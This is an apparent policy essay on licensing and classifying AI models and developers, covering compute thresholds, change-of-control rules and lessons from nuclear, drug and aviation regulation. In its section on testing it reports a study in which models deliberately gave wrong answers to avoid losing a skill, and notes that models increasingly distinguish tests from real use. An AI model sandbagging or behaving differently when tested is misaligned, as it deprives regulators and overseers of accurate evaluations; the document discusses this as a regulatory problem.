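A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Suppose Tarn sells a program that ranks job applicants, and Orrin retrains it to predict how long each applicant would stay in a job. If Tarn had not planned for this change, and it affected the program's accuracy or bias, Orrin would probably become the provider. Orrin would then have to assess and register the altered program and keep technical documents on it, as Tarn had done for the original.

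Tarn would no longer count as the provider of Orrin's version, but it would have to give Orrin necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help. Tarn would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception mainly matters to sellers of general-purpose tools. If Orrin only rebranded the program, the two companies could divide the duties differently by contract.

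Article 25 is useful because it applies even if no company or licence has been sold. It also gives Orrin a reason to consider what its engineers' changes will do before they make them. However, in most cases no authority would have to approve those changes first. Article 25 also does not apply to a share purchase. If Orrin bought Tarn and left the program and its branding unchanged, Tarn would remain the provider.

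The article concerns high-risk systems and does not specify who is responsible for a fine-tuned frontier model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Tarn trained its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a customer would need more than 10^26 FLOP to become the provider. A customer could remove many of the model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute. The threshold spares small companies from heavy duties, but it is a poor test of whether a change has made a model dangerous.

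### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculates that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that Nvidia is paying mainly for the site's central position in open-source AI. The site hosts more than 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it. The purchase would change who controls a major distributor of models without changing who developed the models.

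American law does not license companies that host models, so no AI authority has to approve Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The Justice Department has asked a competition question, whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A safety authority would have other questions, such as whether Nvidia would remove dangerous models promptly and protect the private models that companies store on Hugging Face.

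New York's bill would not give the state a chance to ask them before a share purchase, even if Hugging Face needed a licence as the operator of the high-risk systems it hosts.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in the company's announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) replied that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

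Such promises may depend on the person who makes them. When Huang resigned in November, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concerns that a new leader might not share his commitment to open models. *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* reported that he returned after eleven days, but Hugging Face's users had no say in his departure or return. Under a consent rule, an authority could turn promises like Huang's into licence conditions that bind his successors.

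A review would also have to cover Nvidia's agreements with foreign governments. In December, Huang confirmed to a Senate committee that Nvidia had made a "nonpublic agreement" with China to win approval for its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* reports that the agreement restricted the transfer of critical technology to the United States, although the technologies have not been identified. A foreign government can therefore gain influence over an American company without owning any of it. A register of large shareholders would not show such an agreement, so an authority would have to require buyers to disclose it.

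Private companies sometimes act on a change of control before any regulator does. SpaceX bought the parent company of Cursor, a programming tool that offered OpenAI's models. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI then announced it would withdraw the models from November 2026 because it could not be sure SpaceX would respect its contract. A developer that licensed its weights to another company could similarly reserve the right to end the licence if that company were sold. But OpenAI was protecting its own business, and a developer might tolerate a reckless new owner that paid well.

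### Rescues and investment

The main objection to flat bans on transfer is that they can obstruct a sale that would make a model safer. Suppose Tarn is running out of money and has begun to lose its security staff. Orrin is willing to buy the model and protect it properly, but would need a new licence, which might take a year. By then Tarn's best engineers could have left, and the model's weights would be easier to steal. Investors might also be less willing to fund Tarn if they doubted they could ever sell its business.

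An AI company might need a richer owner even when it isn't failing. An S&P Global analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thought that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". A flat ban on licence transfers that didn't cover share purchases would mainly have obstructed a buyer that wanted the website or its models without the whole company. It would not have stopped Nvidia from providing the money.

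Supporters of consent rules reply that the authority can approve a good buyer and refuse a bad one. This answer is strong when the company has time to wait, but weaker in an emergency, because the nuclear transfer rule sets no deadline for a decision and a bankrupt developer may run out of money within weeks.

The controlled-drug rules allow a faster procedure. A company that is closing its business must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration at least 14 days before it transfers its drugs to another registered company. The transfer may go ahead on the planned date unless an official forbids it. The procedure can be quick because the buyer is already registered. An AI authority could likewise let one licensed developer take over another's model at short notice, and keep the longer review for buyers it has not examined.

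This might favour large companies. Only a few developers would hold frontier licences, so the buyer able to step in fastest would usually be a competitor. The authority could reduce this problem by letting other companies qualify as buyers in advance, or by appointing a temporary manager to guard the weights while it examined those companies.

A consent rule also gives officials power that they could abuse, for example by approving a buyer with political connections and delaying its competitor. President Trump boasted that he had secured Huang's return to Nvidia, although Huang told senators that there was no deal. No licence was involved, but a government that takes such an interest in who runs a company might be tempted to use a licensing power to influence the choice. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal would make such abuse harder.

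Ordinary investment needs a different safeguard. A frontier developer may sell new shares several times a year, and few investors would wait months for permission to buy 2% of it. The law could require consent only for a stake or contract that gave the investor real influence over the model, and notice for smaller stakes. It could presume control at 10% of the voting stock, as New York's Banking Law does. This would cover the 40% investor whom the pathogen rules can miss, while an investor with 12% could avoid needing approval by showing that it had no say in the company's decisions.

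## How classes of registration are set

Whether Orrin needs a licence for Tarn's model depends on how the law sorts models and developers into classes. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so legislators use stand-ins that are easier to measure. The laws and bills in this field use seven of them.

| Measure | What it stands in for | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A model's general ability, before anyone can test it | The developer and, roughly, the owner of the chips | Better methods produce the same ability with less compute |
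| Training cost | Compute, and the developer's resources | An auditor who can see the accounts | Prices fall, and developers disagree about which costs to count |
| Company revenue | Market reach, and the means to comply | Auditors and tax authorities | A well-funded laboratory may sell nothing |
| Number of users | How many people a fault could affect | The company that runs the service | Nobody can count the users of downloaded copies |
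| Field of use | How serious a mistake would be | A regulator who reads the instructions and talks to customers | A general-purpose model has no fixed use |
| Complexity | How hard the system is to understand and predict | Nobody, until the law chooses a unit | Simple systems can be dangerous |
| Measured capability | The harm the model could do or help someone do | Independent testers with enough access | The results come late and may understate what the model can do |

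### Estimating training compute

Developers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (roughly, per weight) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. This gives the usual formula:

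training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose Tarn trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Tarn would have to notify the European Commission, whose threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The model would be well below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act.

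Many recent models are sparse, which means each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula counts only these active parameters. If Orrin trains a sparse model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The estimate would be the same whether the model had 500 billion parameters in total or 2 trillion.

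The owner of a data centre can separately estimate the number of operations, without seeing the model, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. If Tarn rented 16,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the chips would take about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The check is less reliable if Tarn divides the work among several data centres, because each owner sees only part of it.

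The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow both methods and call for an estimate accurate to within 30%. Orrin's true figure could therefore be as high as 1.15 × 10^25, above the European threshold. The guidelines also treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Orrin would probably have the basic duties of a general-purpose provider even if the stricter ones did not apply.

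### Getting more ability from less compute

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, lets a developer reuse ability that somebody else has already paid for. If Tarn's 400-billion-parameter model wrote a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model, this would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, or about 2% of the compute used to train the large model. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate training data, but that adds little to the smaller model's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended definition relies on the number of operations.

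Reinforcement learning raises the question of which training compute a law should count. In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. Each attempt takes about two operations per parameter for every token the model writes, and learning from it takes about six more. If Orrin's model wrote 10 trillion tokens in this way and learned from all of them, it would use another 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^25. A law that counted only the original training run would leave out this additional compute, but including it could move the model into a higher class months after its release.

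Models trained with more compute are not always more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Epoch AI attributed the difference largely to OpenAI's greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Developers can also use compute when a model runs. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers may solve problems that it would fail after writing 1,000, with the same training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A customer with enough money might get dangerous help from a model that looked safe at an ordinary level of use. The developer could also train its next model on the better answers that come from longer reasoning, so that the new model produces them faster. A regulator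 who tests a model for classification therefore has to decide how much compute to allow it during the test.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of these criticisms in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of such thresholds. They argue that compute is the best available way to identify models that need closer scrutiny, but a poor way to decide what their developers must then do. Compute figures are available before training, correlate with ability and risk, and can be checked by outsiders. A threshold also exempts the great majority of developers, whose models fall well below it. Heim and Koessler would use it to trigger notification and testing, then set safeguards based on the test results.

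A threshold used as a filter should be set low and carry light duties, because missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to file a notice and run some tests, which is a small burden for a company that has just completed a very large training run. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody carries out the tests that would have exposed it. A low threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it meant waiting a year for a licence.

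Since 2024, distillation and reasoning have made it more likely that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models will miss dangerous ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in September 2024. He warned that such a law could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

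Testing measures a model's capabilities directly rather than through a proxy, but a law that relied on tests alone would leave most of the training run uncovered. Testers may also fail to find the wording or tools that bring out an ability, and the model may do badly on purpose. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers. A law that moves high-scoring models into a stricter class would give both the model and its developer a similar incentive to keep scores low.

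### Cost, revenue and users

Although companies keep accounts, training cost is a difficult measure to use because the price of a given amount of compute changes quickly. Tarn's run would take about 25 million chip-hours, which cost $50 million at $2 an hour and $25 million at $1. SB 1047 combined a cost of $100 million with 10^26 operations and set the price using average cloud rates at the start of training. This prevented developers that owned their chips from claiming that the chips cost nothing, but falling prices could still weaken the threshold, as they could the 2025 model law's $1 billion floor.

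Revenue is easier to verify than cost but is a weaker indicator of danger. It mainly shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without offering a product. Such a company would have fallen below the RAISE Act's $500 million revenue threshold however much it spent on training.

Counting users works best for harms that grow with an audience. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act includes the number of users among several factors that can place a model in the systemic-risk category, and presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the market. But user counts are a poor measure of the danger from a model that can help design a pathogen, because a single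 malicious user is enough to make it dangerous.

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment proposal, Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for regulating companies instead of models. They say the features of a single model are an unstable basis for a law because developers change how they build models so often. Many of a regulator's concerns also involve the company as a whole, such as its protection against theft and its use of models in its own research. A trigger based on total annual spending covers all of these. It also removes the incentive to design a model that stays just below a compute threshold.

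Like that $1 billion floor, a test based on total spending could miss a small developer that built a powerful model cheaply. It could also catch a carmaker that spent billions on self-driving software but had no general-purpose model, unless the law excluded such work.

New York's Act and the FRONTIER Act use both kinds of test, but a developer must meet every test to enter the stricter classes. A law that applied to developers who met any one of the tests would miss fewer dangerous developers but cover more harmless ones. Covering more harmless developers might be acceptable for a duty to register, which costs little, but much less so for a licence.

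### Bills that would sort every system

Several bills in the Philippines and Nigeria would sort all kinds of AI systems by risk. In the Philippines, Senator Pia Cayetano's Senate Bill 25 would have a national commission classify each registered system as high, moderate or low risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act (AIRA/SBN-25) including authorisation of goods or services*. High-risk systems would need an assessment of their effects, a privacy review and a sustainability screening before anyone could use them. The bill therefore combines registration for most systems with approval regulation for the riskiest.

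The Inquirer's *Bill that seeks to regulate use of artificial intelligence filed in Senate* reports that developing or deploying an unregistered system could bring a fine of 500,000 to 5 million pesos, six months to three years in prison, or both. A restaurant with an unregistered booking assistant could apparently face the same range of penalties as a hospital with an unregistered diagnostic system, though a court could give the restaurant a lighter sentence.

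House Bill 57, reproduced in Policy Observatory's *An Act Instituting the National Artificial Intelligence Code of the Philippines* (2025), would create a national registry under a new bureau. The bureau would decide which systems are high-risk using five factors:

- the system's potential to affect fundamental rights;
- its use in critical sectors, such as health, finance and policing;
- its autonomy and lack of human oversight;
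- its use for profiling, biometric identification or surveillance;
- the scale of its deployment.

The bill classifies systems partly by scale but not by complexity. It gives no numbers or weights, so a bank could not tell from the text whether a credit-scoring program with 50,000 customers was high-risk. Yet section 24 requires banks to submit "high-risk models for registration and classification", so they must know the class before the bureau assigns it. An unregistered high-risk system could cost its operator up to 5 million pesos, although the bureau could give first-time violators time to correct the mistake.

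The size of the business would also affect some duties. The bureau could set simpler rules for small employers that use AI in hiring, and could waive some reports for low-volume or low-impact uses in finance. The finance waiver fits the purpose of a risk class better than the small-employer rule, because an unfair rejection does the same harm to a job applicant whether the employer has ten employees or ten thousand.

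Philippine legislators also disagree about whether to register companies or systems. House Bill 13 would set up a public database of AI companies and laboratories, updated monthly, that lists their violations, but it has no risk classes (Policy Observatory's *An Act Establishing a Regulatory Framework*, 2025). A substitute bill, which a House working group was still discussing in July 2026, would register only systems. At a University of the Philippines forum in May, 57% of those polled wanted to register both, and 52% favoured four risk tiers, from prohibited to minimal (UP-CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*). The poll is weak evidence of wider opinion, because the forum's 138 participants came mostly from bodies with an interest in the law. But there is a good argument for registering both, since officials could look up what a system does and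 then use the company's entry to find everything else that the developer has built.

A 2023 Nigerian bill would have required anyone who develops, imports, distributes or uses an AI system to register and obtain approval. TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users* (2025) reports that the bill ranks systems from low to high risk, and that the requirement would mainly affect businesses rather than people who use a chatbot at home.

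A separate bill, the National Assembly of Nigeria's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill 2025* (2025), has gone further in the legislature but contains no risk classes of its own. Under section 65, the regulator "may" create them by regulation, with a minister's approval, after considering eight factors, including the system's purpose, the extent of its use, the severity of possible harm, whether the effects are reversible and which groups of people are affected. Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* identifies the regulator as the National Information Technology Development Agency and advises companies to watch for its guidance on classification. The bill's chapter on AI also imposes no general duty to register, though the agency could perhaps add one by regulation. In July 2026 the chairman of the Senate's technology committee said that the bill was at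 its third reading and would pass within weeks (Okonji, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, 2026).

Two of the eight factors the agency would consider are how much control the developer has over the system and how well the developer can reduce the risks. The same program could therefore be in a lower class under Tarn than under Orrin, and selling it to Orrin could move it to a higher class without any change to its code. Few other schemes tie a system's class to the competence of whoever runs it.

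Section 64 of the Nigerian bill requires developers to keep records in line with a system's "complexity and risk profile", so complexity affects the paperwork but not the class. This is probably the right use for it, because a short program that controls an insulin pump can kill somebody, while a complicated system takes more explaining whether or not it is dangerous.

### Medical devices, reactors and pathogens

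The US FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control is needed to be reasonably sure that they are safe and effective. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general rules. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards, and most makers must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as heart valves, generally need approval based on clinical evidence.

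A new type of device with no equivalent automatically starts in Class III. Its maker can then ask the FDA to move it down by showing that lighter controls would be enough. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the product best. A similar rule for AI would place a model with no close predecessor in the top class until its developer had evidence for a lower one. Classifying models by equivalence would be riskier, because Tarn could compare each new model with the last, and five small increases in ability could add up to a large one that nobody had examined as a whole. The FDA can also reclassify an entire type of device when new information appears, either on its own initiative or after a petition. It must first publish a proposal and consult an expert panel.

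Nuclear reactors are classified partly by purpose. Commercial power reactors and research reactors need different classes of licence, and Congress told the NRC to regulate research reactors no more than safety requires. A research reactor may sell some energy or services, but it needs a commercial licence if too much of its funding comes from those sales.

Within the research class, a reactor counts as a "testing facility" if its thermal power exceeds 10 megawatts, or if it exceeds 1 megawatt and has one of several riskier features, such as a loop through the core for experiments on fuel. An AI law could copy this design by setting a high compute threshold for all models and a lower one for those trained on biological data or able to run for long periods without supervision. Reactors are easier to keep within a class than models are, because an operator may not exceed its licensed power without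 an amendment from the NRC, and instruments show how much power the reactor produces. Tarn's model, by contrast, might become more capable if a customer connected it to better software.

The federal list of dangerous pathogens names each one it covers. The Departments of Health and Agriculture choose them using criteria such as the harm a pathogen causes, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. They must review the list at least every two years. The most dangerous pathogens, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, are classed as Tier 1. Those who hold them need stronger security and closer checks on their staff.

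Laboratories can ask the departments to exclude a weakened strain. If somebody later alters the strain and restores its virulence, the exclusion no longer applies. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is a close parallel. If fine-tuning removes the refusals, a classification that relied on them should lapse too. However, the change is harder to detect in a model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune it at home, whereas a laboratory that works on a listed pathogen is registered and open to inspection.

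### Moving between classes

A scheme has to specify who can start a reclassification and what evidence they need. The authority should be able to move a model up after a test, an incident or a credible outside report, and the developer should be able to apply to have it moved down. Some events should trigger a new assessment automatically, such as further reinforcement learning, access to powerful new tools, or a sale to a company with weaker security. The scheme also has to specify which class applies until the authority decides. If the old class still applies, the developer gains by delaying. If the higher class applies at once, the developer may have to suspend a product because of a mistaken report, so the authority would need a short deadline and the developer a quick route of appeal.

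The law needs a margin for borderline cases. If actual compute can be 30% higher than estimated, any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 might exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25. The law could require developers in that band to show their calculations, without giving them the full duties of the higher class. It also needs a rule against splitting, so that Tarn cannot divide one training run between two subsidiaries and report half from each.

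Developers near a threshold might move in and out of a class every few months. The Digital Services Act prevents this for large platforms, which lose their status only after a full year below 45 million users. Such a delay suits measures that rise and fall, such as revenue or user numbers. It makes less sense for capability, because a model that has shown a dangerous ability probably still has it.

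A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. If the law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the number of newly covered models would stay at about 14 to 16 a year. This relative threshold keeps the regulator's work manageable. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 could still do so after a larger one appears in 2028, so a relative threshold works better for finding new risks than for deciding when old ones have ended.

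The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested a compromise to a Canadian parliamentary committee studying Bill C-27, which lapsed in 2025. The law would start with a registration threshold of 10^26 operations, and the regulator would adjust the criteria as evidence of danger and misuse came in, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. (The transcript has "operations per second", but the American threshold he wanted to match counted total operations.) The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to adjust criteria, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the member states' governments. In California, a state department will recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature must enact them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise thresholds but not lower them, so they could not respond if cheaper models turned out to be dangerous.

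Regulators can also change a system's duties without changing its class. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify for which high-risk systems some obligations may be limited because other product laws already give equal protection. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* forbids any limit that would reduce the overall level of protection.

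When an authority lowers a threshold, registration or licensing rules can start to apply to models that people already use. The developers of those models need time to register or apply for a licence, and a rule on whether they may keep operating while they wait. The authority has to settle an open model's class before the developer publishes the weights, because a later change would in practice bind only the developer's new versions and companies that offer the model as a service.

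## What a risk-based licence has to specify

A model's class determines only whether its developer needs a licence. The licence itself needs terms, each of which prevents a problem. The table shows what could happen if the authority left a term out of Tarn's licence.

| Term | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Tarn cannot tell whether it needs a licence |
| Licensed activity | Tarn needs permission to release a model but can train and use it privately without any |
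| Risk standard | Officials can approve or refuse any model, and nobody can show that they were wrong |
| Evidence, and who supplies it | Tarn chooses the tests and submits the favourable results |
| Operating conditions | Tarn passes the review with its safeguards on, then switches them off |
| Changes that need approval | Every small correction waits for a review, or a very different model runs under an old approval |
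| Duration | A licence based on tests from 2027 is still valid in 2040 |
| Incident duties | The authority hears about a failure from the victim |
| Suspension and revocation | The authority can fine Tarn but cannot stop the model |
| Time limits | Officials can block a model by never answering |
| Appeal | A mistaken or biased refusal stands |
| Funding and staff | Officials approve applications that they had no time to examine |

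New York's licensing bill has no risk standard for most systems and no deadline for a first decision. Regulators of reactors, medicines and aircraft have spent decades working out terms like these, and several of their rules are responses to disasters.

### Which activities need permission

Nuclear regulators traditionally approve reactors in two steps. A company first asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit and submits a preliminary analysis of how the plant could fail. NRC staff and an independent advisory committee review the analysis, and the commission holds a hearing. During construction, the company completes the design and submits a final analysis. The NRC grants an operating licence only if the company has built the plant as approved and can run it without undue risk to the public.

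Under this system, a company can spend billions on a plant it never gets to run. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially, largely because local officials would not take part in an evacuation plan. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence instead. It covers construction and operation, and lists in advance the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass before the operator loads fuel.

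A combined licence would suit Tarn, which would know before an expensive training run what results its model had to achieve. But a model, unlike a reactor, can develop unexpected abilities along the way, so the licence would have to let the authority add tests during training.

### How much risk is acceptable

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. Under one of them, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows a reactor to add about 5 in 10 million. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

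Nobody can observe such a small risk directly, so engineers calculate it from more common failures. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup generators all fail on one occasion in 1,000, it will have a total blackout about once in 20,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of many such sequences to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. The NRC's benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The commission uses these goals to guide its rules and does not require each plant to prove that it meets them. By convention in aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

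AI has no agreed equivalent, and the calculation method is hard to transfer. Engineers know how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophic misuse of AI. Attackers also search for weaknesses, so safeguards don't fail at random the way equipment does. Safeguards may also share blind spots. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests, Tarn might calculate that one in 10,000 gets past both. But if both miss the same requests, the true figure is one in 100.

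Regulators could ask how much a model adds to what people can already do. Guha and colleagues criticise proposals that skip this comparison. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had helped students without scientific training to identify possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and they suggest that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more to prevent an attack. They looked at early chatbots, so regulators cannot use their comparison to judge what a later model adds.

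A comparative standard needs a fixed baseline. If the authority compared Tarn's model with whatever was on the market at the time, every release by a competitor would loosen the standard. The licence could instead compare the model with the tools available on a particular date.

### What counts as evidence

Drug regulation has some of the most developed rules on evidence. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. Phase 1 trials usually test the drug's safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials up to several thousand. To sell the drug, the company needs "substantial evidence" that it works, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA traditionally expected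 two successful trials, though since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

The later trials find problems that the earlier ones miss. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that looked promising in Phase 2 but failed in Phase 3. Fourteen were ineffective, one was unsafe, and seven were both.

Tarn's licence could similarly require it to test a model in isolation, then with a small group of outside users, and only then with the public. Tarn would also have to file its test plan in advance, so that it could not drop a test after seeing a bad result. But a trial of 3,000 patients works because those patients resemble the people who will take the drug, whereas no group of 3,000 testers can represent the most skilful attacker who will use Tarn's model.

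General-purpose models are also hard to design tests for. Guha and colleagues point out that car crash tests imitate common accidents, but developers do not build general-purpose models for any particular task, so a regulator cannot know in advance which uses to imitate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the regulator learns little about how it will behave afterwards.

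One response is to ask the developer for an argument as well as test scores. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could submit a safety case before deployment, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Tarn might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model from causing one, or that the model would behave safely even if it had the opportunity to do harm. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, poor results on a hacking test support the claim that the model is too weak, but they don't show whether Tarn's controls work.

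A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI authority would need staff who could look for what Tarn's argument had left out.

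### Who supplies the evidence

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to make findings on its behalf. This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and let it act on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

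The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf.

The authority would be tempted to delegate AI assessments to Tarn, because the people who best understand Tarn's model work there. It could let them run routine tests but make the most important findings itself, such as whether the model can escape from a secure computer system. It would also need direct access to the test results, because an early assessment can become outdated during development, as Boeing's changes showed.

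### How specific the conditions should be

Operating conditions can be principles or rules. A principle might require Tarn to keep its model secure, while a rule might require two employees to approve every copy of the weights. Rules make the developer's duties clearer and easier to follow, and they cost the regulator less to enforce. But they can encourage developers to comply with the wording and neglect its purpose, and they go out of date, whereas principles adapt to new methods.

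Schuett and colleagues apply this distinction to nine safety practices. They think legislators can already write specific rules about what information developers must report. For preventing misuse, they would set an objective, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks, and let the developer choose the method. They recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

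Schuett and colleagues list several assumptions behind this advice. One is that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. If regulators cannot judge this either, a principle leaves Tarn to supervise itself. The approach therefore needs expert staff from the first day, and Schuett and colleagues call for governments to build up that expertise urgently.

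### Changes and renewal

Developers update AI systems often, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new licence. Older regimes sort changes by their effect on safety. A drug company must get approval before making a major change to its manufacturing process, may make some moderate changes after giving notice, and can report minor ones once a year. A reactor operator may change its plant without NRC approval unless the change would, for example, increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally.

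Under a newer FDA procedure for medical devices that use AI, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. One approval then covers every change within the plan. Guha and colleagues doubt that the same approach would suit frontier models, which have a much wider range of uses than a program that reads X-rays. Tarn could still use it for predictable changes, such as regular updates to its safety filters.

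The 737 MAX also shows the danger of approving changes one at a time. Boeing sought an amendment to the original 737's type certificate, which dated from 1967, instead of a new certificate. The FAA applied many current standards to the new version, but its review concentrated on what had changed. An AI licence could reduce this danger by requiring each update to be compared with the last version the authority examined in full.

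Renewing a licence forces a full examination. American reactor licences last up to 40 years, which suits a plant that changes slowly but would be far too long for a frontier model. Mark and Scher argue that a licence without an expiry date could also give the developer a lasting legal entitlement that the government would find harder to take away. But Guha and colleagues warn that frequent renewals could overwhelm the authority.

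### Incidents and emergency powers

Reactor operators must report the most serious events to the NRC within an hour and others within four or eight hours, then submit a detailed written report within 60 days. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and other workers to report near misses, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within 10 days. An AI licence could offer similar protection to a developer that promptly reported a model's failed attempt to escape. Without that protection, Tarn's employees might hesitate to record a problem that had harmed nobody.

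The authority must also be able to act on a report. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, when aviation authorities in China, Europe and elsewhere had already done so. The FAA had the legal power to act sooner, but officials wanted more evidence first. A licence could specify in advance some of the evidence that would be enough to act on, for example by requiring a pause whenever a model gained unauthorised access to the internet.

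Under the American constitution, the government may need to hold a hearing before it revokes a licence. Mark and Scher cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be liable. But courts have let officials act before a hearing in emergencies, for example by seizing diseased food. An AI authority could probably suspend a dangerous model at once if it held a hearing soon afterwards.

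### Deadlines, appeals and free speech

Requiring a licence to release a model may also restrict speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, which give instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over a licensing requirement for encryption software. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech, so they advise legislators to assume that the protection is strong.

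On that assumption, the licensing system would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a duty on the government to justify any refusal.

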